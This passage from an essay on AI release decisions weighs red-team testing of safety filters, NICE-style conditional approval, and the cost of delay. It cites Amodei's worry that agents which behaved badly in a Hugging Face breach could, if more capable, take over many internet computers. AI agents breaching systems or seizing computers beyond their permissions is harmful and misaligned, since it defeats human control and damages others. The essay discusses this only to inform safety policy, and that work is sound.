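| Novice trial | Light or strong safeguards if reassuring, limited access if alarming | 8 | 5.5 to 7.8 | Strike out for now |

The values are ranges because they depend on the probability of danger. At 40%, for example, the company expects to lose 22.8 units without the attack. If the red team finds no serious hole, the chance that the filters fail drops to 10%, and the expected loss with strong safeguards is 12.6. If the red team finds one, the chance rises to 90% and the company stays with limited access, where the expected loss is still 22.8. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected loss with the attack averages 17.7, and the attack is worth the difference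 of 5.1.

| Action | Expected loss before the attack | If there is no serious hole | If there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light safeguards | 25 to 40 | 25 to 40 | 25 to 40 |
| Strong safeguards | 18.8 to 27 | 9.8 to 12.6 | 27.8 to 41.4 |
| Limited access | 21.8 to 22.8 | 21.8 to 22.8 | 21.8 to 22.8 |
| Hold back | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If the red team finds no serious hole, strong safeguards are then the best choice for both the optimist and the pessimist. The novice trial can no longer change the decision for this release, because even the optimist would still see a 6.9% probability of danger after a reassuring result, and the company would switch to light safeguards only below 6.2%. No tests remain on the list, so the company stops testing and releases the model after two weeks, although the reviewers still disagree about how dangerous it is.

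If the red team had found a serious hole in the filters, both reviewers would have chosen limited access. The novice trial would have been worth considering again, because at a 25% probability of danger its value would have been 9.9 units, more than its cost. Repairing the filters and attacking them again would probably be quicker than running the trial. The second attack should use new methods, because Fazl Barez's warning about training a model to pass particular tests also applies to filters.

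The same rule can also lead the company to hold the model back. Suppose the danger came from the model's own behaviour, so that vetting users did nothing to reduce it and limited access to a dangerous model would lose 100 units. After a failed safeguard test, holding back would have the lowest expected loss for the pessimist, at 30, compared with 40 for light safeguards, 41.4 for strong safeguards and 52 for limited access.

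For the signposts, the company can calculate how much bad news it would take to change the decision. At a 40% probability of danger, strong safeguards stop being the best choice once the chance that they fail passes 38%. The company might agree on these:

| Signpost | Response |
|---|---|
| An outsider finds a jailbreak that works on most dangerous questions | Restrict the model to vetted users within a day, then repair and retest the filters |
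| New tools raise the model's biology scores by an amount agreed in advance | Return to step 3 |
| A novice trial, finished after release, finds little or no help from AI | Consider loosening the filters |

Retraining the filters may be too slow to stop an attacker, so the company restricts access first and retrains afterwards.

A real model poses several dangers, so the company would have to repeat the steps for each one and adopt protections strict enough for all of them. The company would also miss any danger that nobody had listed.

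### Approval with research

Health services have had to make similar decisions for decades, and they have options between yes and no. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the National Health Service in England should pay for, often soon after a drug is licensed, when evidence is most limited. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes four decisions a body like NICE can make.

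| Decision | Who gets the treatment |
|---|---|
| Approve | All suitable patients |
| Approval with research | All suitable patients, while research continues |
| Only in research | Patients who take part in a suitable study |
| Reject | Nobody |

The committee first asks whether the treatment is good value on present evidence. It also has to consider whether more research is worth its cost, whether approval would prevent that research, and whether approval would commit money that nobody can recover.

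Approval can prevent research because doctors may consider it unethical to give half the patients in a trial the older treatment once the new one is available to everyone. The manufacturer also has less reason to pay for a trial. The committee then has to weigh the benefit to current patients against the benefit of the evidence to later patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early approval would give current patients 100 extra years of healthy life but prevent a trial that would have given later patients 300. Claxton and colleagues would then restrict the treatment to research, even though it looks worthwhile today.

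Irrecoverable costs are another reason to wait. *Unifying Research and Reimbursement Decisions* (McKenna, Soares and colleagues) applied the checklist to a treatment for chronic angina. An earlier report, *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2011), found the same treatment only just good value. The treatment requires special equipment and a large initial outlay on each patient. Chronic angina patients can start it later, so a health service can wait for the evidence before deciding whether to pay for it.

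Sometimes only wide use can supply the evidence, as with rare side effects. In such cases, Claxton and colleagues would consider approving a treatment that looks like poor value if what doctors learn from its use is worth more than the loss in the meantime.

By analogy, a developer that releases a model with strong safeguards and keeps testing it has chosen approval with research. Limited access resembles "only in research", but only if the developer uses it to learn something. Releasing a model on the developer's own servers prevents little research, because testers can continue and real use reveals common faults. Publishing a model's weights is more like the angina equipment, because the developer can't undo it. A developer might therefore be right to keep the weights private even if publishing them looked beneficial on average.

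The analogy is weakest for evidence that comes only from wide use, because learning from use is tolerable when a side effect harms one patient at a time, but not when the harm could be a catastrophe.

In 2011, Claxton and colleagues concluded that NICE had no credible way to enforce a manufacturer's promise to do research after a treatment was approved. If the manufacturer never did the study, NICE would still have the same evidence that had led it to approve the treatment, so patients could fairly ask why it was now taking the treatment away. A regulator that let a developer release a model on condition that it finished its tests afterwards would have the same problem. The regulator could avoid this by requiring strict safeguards until the results arrived, so that the developer would lose by delaying the tests.

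A regulator's standards can also drift. *NICE and Fair?*, a 2019 study of NICE's policies from 1999 to 2018, found that the institute had become more lenient about evidence. A later paper, *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles*, describes the result as faster access to new medicines with less confidence about their effects. Writing down thresholds in advance would at least make such a change visible.

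### A case from surgery

*Decision uncertainty and value of further research* (Ciani, Epstein and colleagues, 2018) applies the checklist to a real device, a fabric tube for repairing complex aneurysms in the abdomen. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst. The usual repair is open surgery, but surgeons can instead thread the tube into the artery, where small windows in it let blood reach the kidneys.

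No randomised trial had compared the two operations. In the seven observational studies, estimates of the odds of dying soon after surgery ranged from about five times as high with the tube to about a fifth as high. The tube cost £16,500. On the researchers' central estimate, it added about £15,600 to the lifetime cost of treating each patient and gained 0.21 years of healthy life, which is roughly £75,000 for each healthy year. NICE's usual limit is £20,000 to £30,000, and the tube had a 9% chance of being good value at £20,000.

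A committee that looked only at the average would have rejected the tube. Ciani and colleagues instead estimated the value of perfect information, meaning what it would be worth to remove all uncertainty about the tube. They estimated that about 1,800 British patients a year could have the operation and put the value at £11.2 million over ten years, which was too little to justify a large, long and expensive trial.

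But 92% of that value came from one uncertainty, the risk of dying around the time of the operation. Researchers can measure this risk in weeks, so a short trial, or even a well-designed observational study, might settle the decision. Ciani and colleagues judged that "only in research" would be appropriate.

They also considered whether surgeons might get better at the operation with practice. Finding out could have required wide use, which would have been a reason to approve the tube while research continued. But a German analysis of more than 40,000 patients had found almost no improvement with experience, which largely removed that reason.

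The hypothetical AI company was in a similar position. It decided against the long trial that would have answered the broadest question and ran a shorter test of the uncertainty most likely to change its decision.

### Who decides, and who has to prove what

A developer that wants to release quickly could abuse this rule, without lying about any result, by declaring that no further test is worth running. Suppose the company in the example skipped the default in step 3 and claimed that its untested filters had only a 5% chance of failing. If the red team then found a serious hole, the chance would rise to 32%, still below the 38% at which the pessimist would switch to limited access. Since even that result wouldn't change the decision, the rule would give the red team's test no value, and the company could cancel it.

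The company therefore shouldn't choose the starting probabilities alone. Under the default of 50% for untested safeguards, the developer has to produce evidence if it wants a lower number. The company shouldn't set the losses alone either, since it may not count all the harm to outsiders. A regulator could set defaults for both and leave the rest to the developer.

A developer that wants to stop testing should have to prove more if it plans to use light safeguards than if it plans to use strong ones, because missing safeguards do far more harm than needless ones. If it adopts strong safeguards, it should have to show that outsiders have attacked them. If it uses light safeguards, it should have to show, for each remaining test, why no plausible result would justify more protection.

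An over-cautious regulator may ask for one more test, and a testing company may recommend one because it sells tests. Anyone who demands another test should therefore have to name a result that would change what the developer does. If they can't, the test belongs in a research programme and shouldn't delay the release.

Outsiders can check all this only if they can see inside the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes giving evaluators access like that of employees, so they can verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, according to Amodei. They would be well placed to notice if a company left an inconvenient test off its list or moved a threshold after seeing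 a score. Anthropic has acknowledged that people have a reason to move a threshold when crossing it is expensive.

Access alone doesn't make evaluators independent. Barez, in his comments to the Science Media Centre, also warned that companies might use third-party evaluation to shape regulation for their own benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and makes his view clear in the subtitle, "Not Dario Amodei". The evaluators would be more useful if a public body appointed them and received their reports directly. It could let a developer proceed without its approval in routine cases and step in only when the evaluators disputed the list.

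### Waiting for better tests

Someone could accept that today's tests can reveal nothing more about a model and still want to delay its release, because next year's tests may be better. Amodei's September essay is the most prominent recent argument for slowing down to learn more. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. He now thinks models can provide almost endless insight into what can go wrong. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even a year or two more before models reached critical levels of ability, and they used that time well.

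Two developments changed his mind. Progress in AI has been much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. The breach of Hugging Face also convinced him that a group of agents that behaved just as badly but was more capable could cause catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over a large share of the computers on the internet.

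His argument is about developing new tests and safeguards, and it doesn't support repeating a saturated quiz. Development has a separate value and needs its own entry on the list. Suppose a team has a 50% chance of building a better test in ten weeks, and the test would be worth 3 units to each of the next ten releases. The project's expected value is 15 units, so it may well deserve funding. But holding back the current model until the test was ready would lose 10 units and gain an expected 1.5 for that release. The company should build the test and release the current model with strong safeguards in the meantime. If it is already holding a model back because the model's safeguards failed, it can wait for the new test without adding any delay.

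This calculation leaves out Amodei's point about speed. If a good test takes six months to build and models outgrow their tests every four months, testers will keep falling further behind, however sensibly each company handles each release. Only slower development or faster test-building would fix that. Amodei calls for coordination to slow development, first among companies in democratic countries and then between governments.

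Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could help the leading company keep its lead. This is a good reason for someone else to decide how fast development should go, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about what researchers could do with the extra time.

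### The cost of waiting

Waiting also harms people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made the best-known version of this argument about self-driving cars in their 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises their findings.

Kalra and Groves simulated 500 futures for American roads. In one, self-driving cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They improve with experience until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and by 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In another, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and save 580,000 lives by 2070. According to RAND, early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every scenario. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of a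 company developing autonomous vehicles, and said he had no influence on the report.

The argument applies well to ordinary AI mistakes. If a medical model makes fewer errors than the doctors it assists, delaying its release until it is perfect harms patients, and the developer can correct many of its remaining faults as they appear.

The comparison carries over less well to catastrophes. Self-driving cars crash a few at a time, so engineers can learn from each accident and regulators can take a bad design off the road before it has killed many people. For an AI model that might help someone start a pandemic, even the first accident could be intolerable. The comparison also starts with cars that are already safer than human drivers, and RAND acknowledged that nobody had an accepted way to establish this before the cars were in wide use.

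The deaths caused by delay still count, and a rough calculation can compare them with the deaths it might prevent. Suppose a model would save 1,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research, but might also contribute to a catastrophe that killed 10 million people. A four-week delay would lead to about 77 deaths. On average, it would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of the catastrophe by more than about 1 in 130,000. If the model would save 100,000 lives a year, the delay would have to reduce the chance by more than about 1 in 1,300.

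No test can measure a change of 1 in 130,000 in the chance of a single event, but a developer can still judge whether the delay would reduce the risk at all. A four-week delay would lose 77 lives however the developer used the time. It could easily reduce the risk if the developer spent it repairing a known hole in the filters, but not if they spent it rerunning a saturated quiz.

Kalra didn't recommend releasing cars as soon as they beat the average driver. She thought one bad crash could cause a backlash that stopped the industry, and that the right point was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. An AI developer can give medical researchers the model early while keeping it from the general public, an option carmakers mostly lacked. In the example, that would save some of the 77 lives while engineers repaired the filters.
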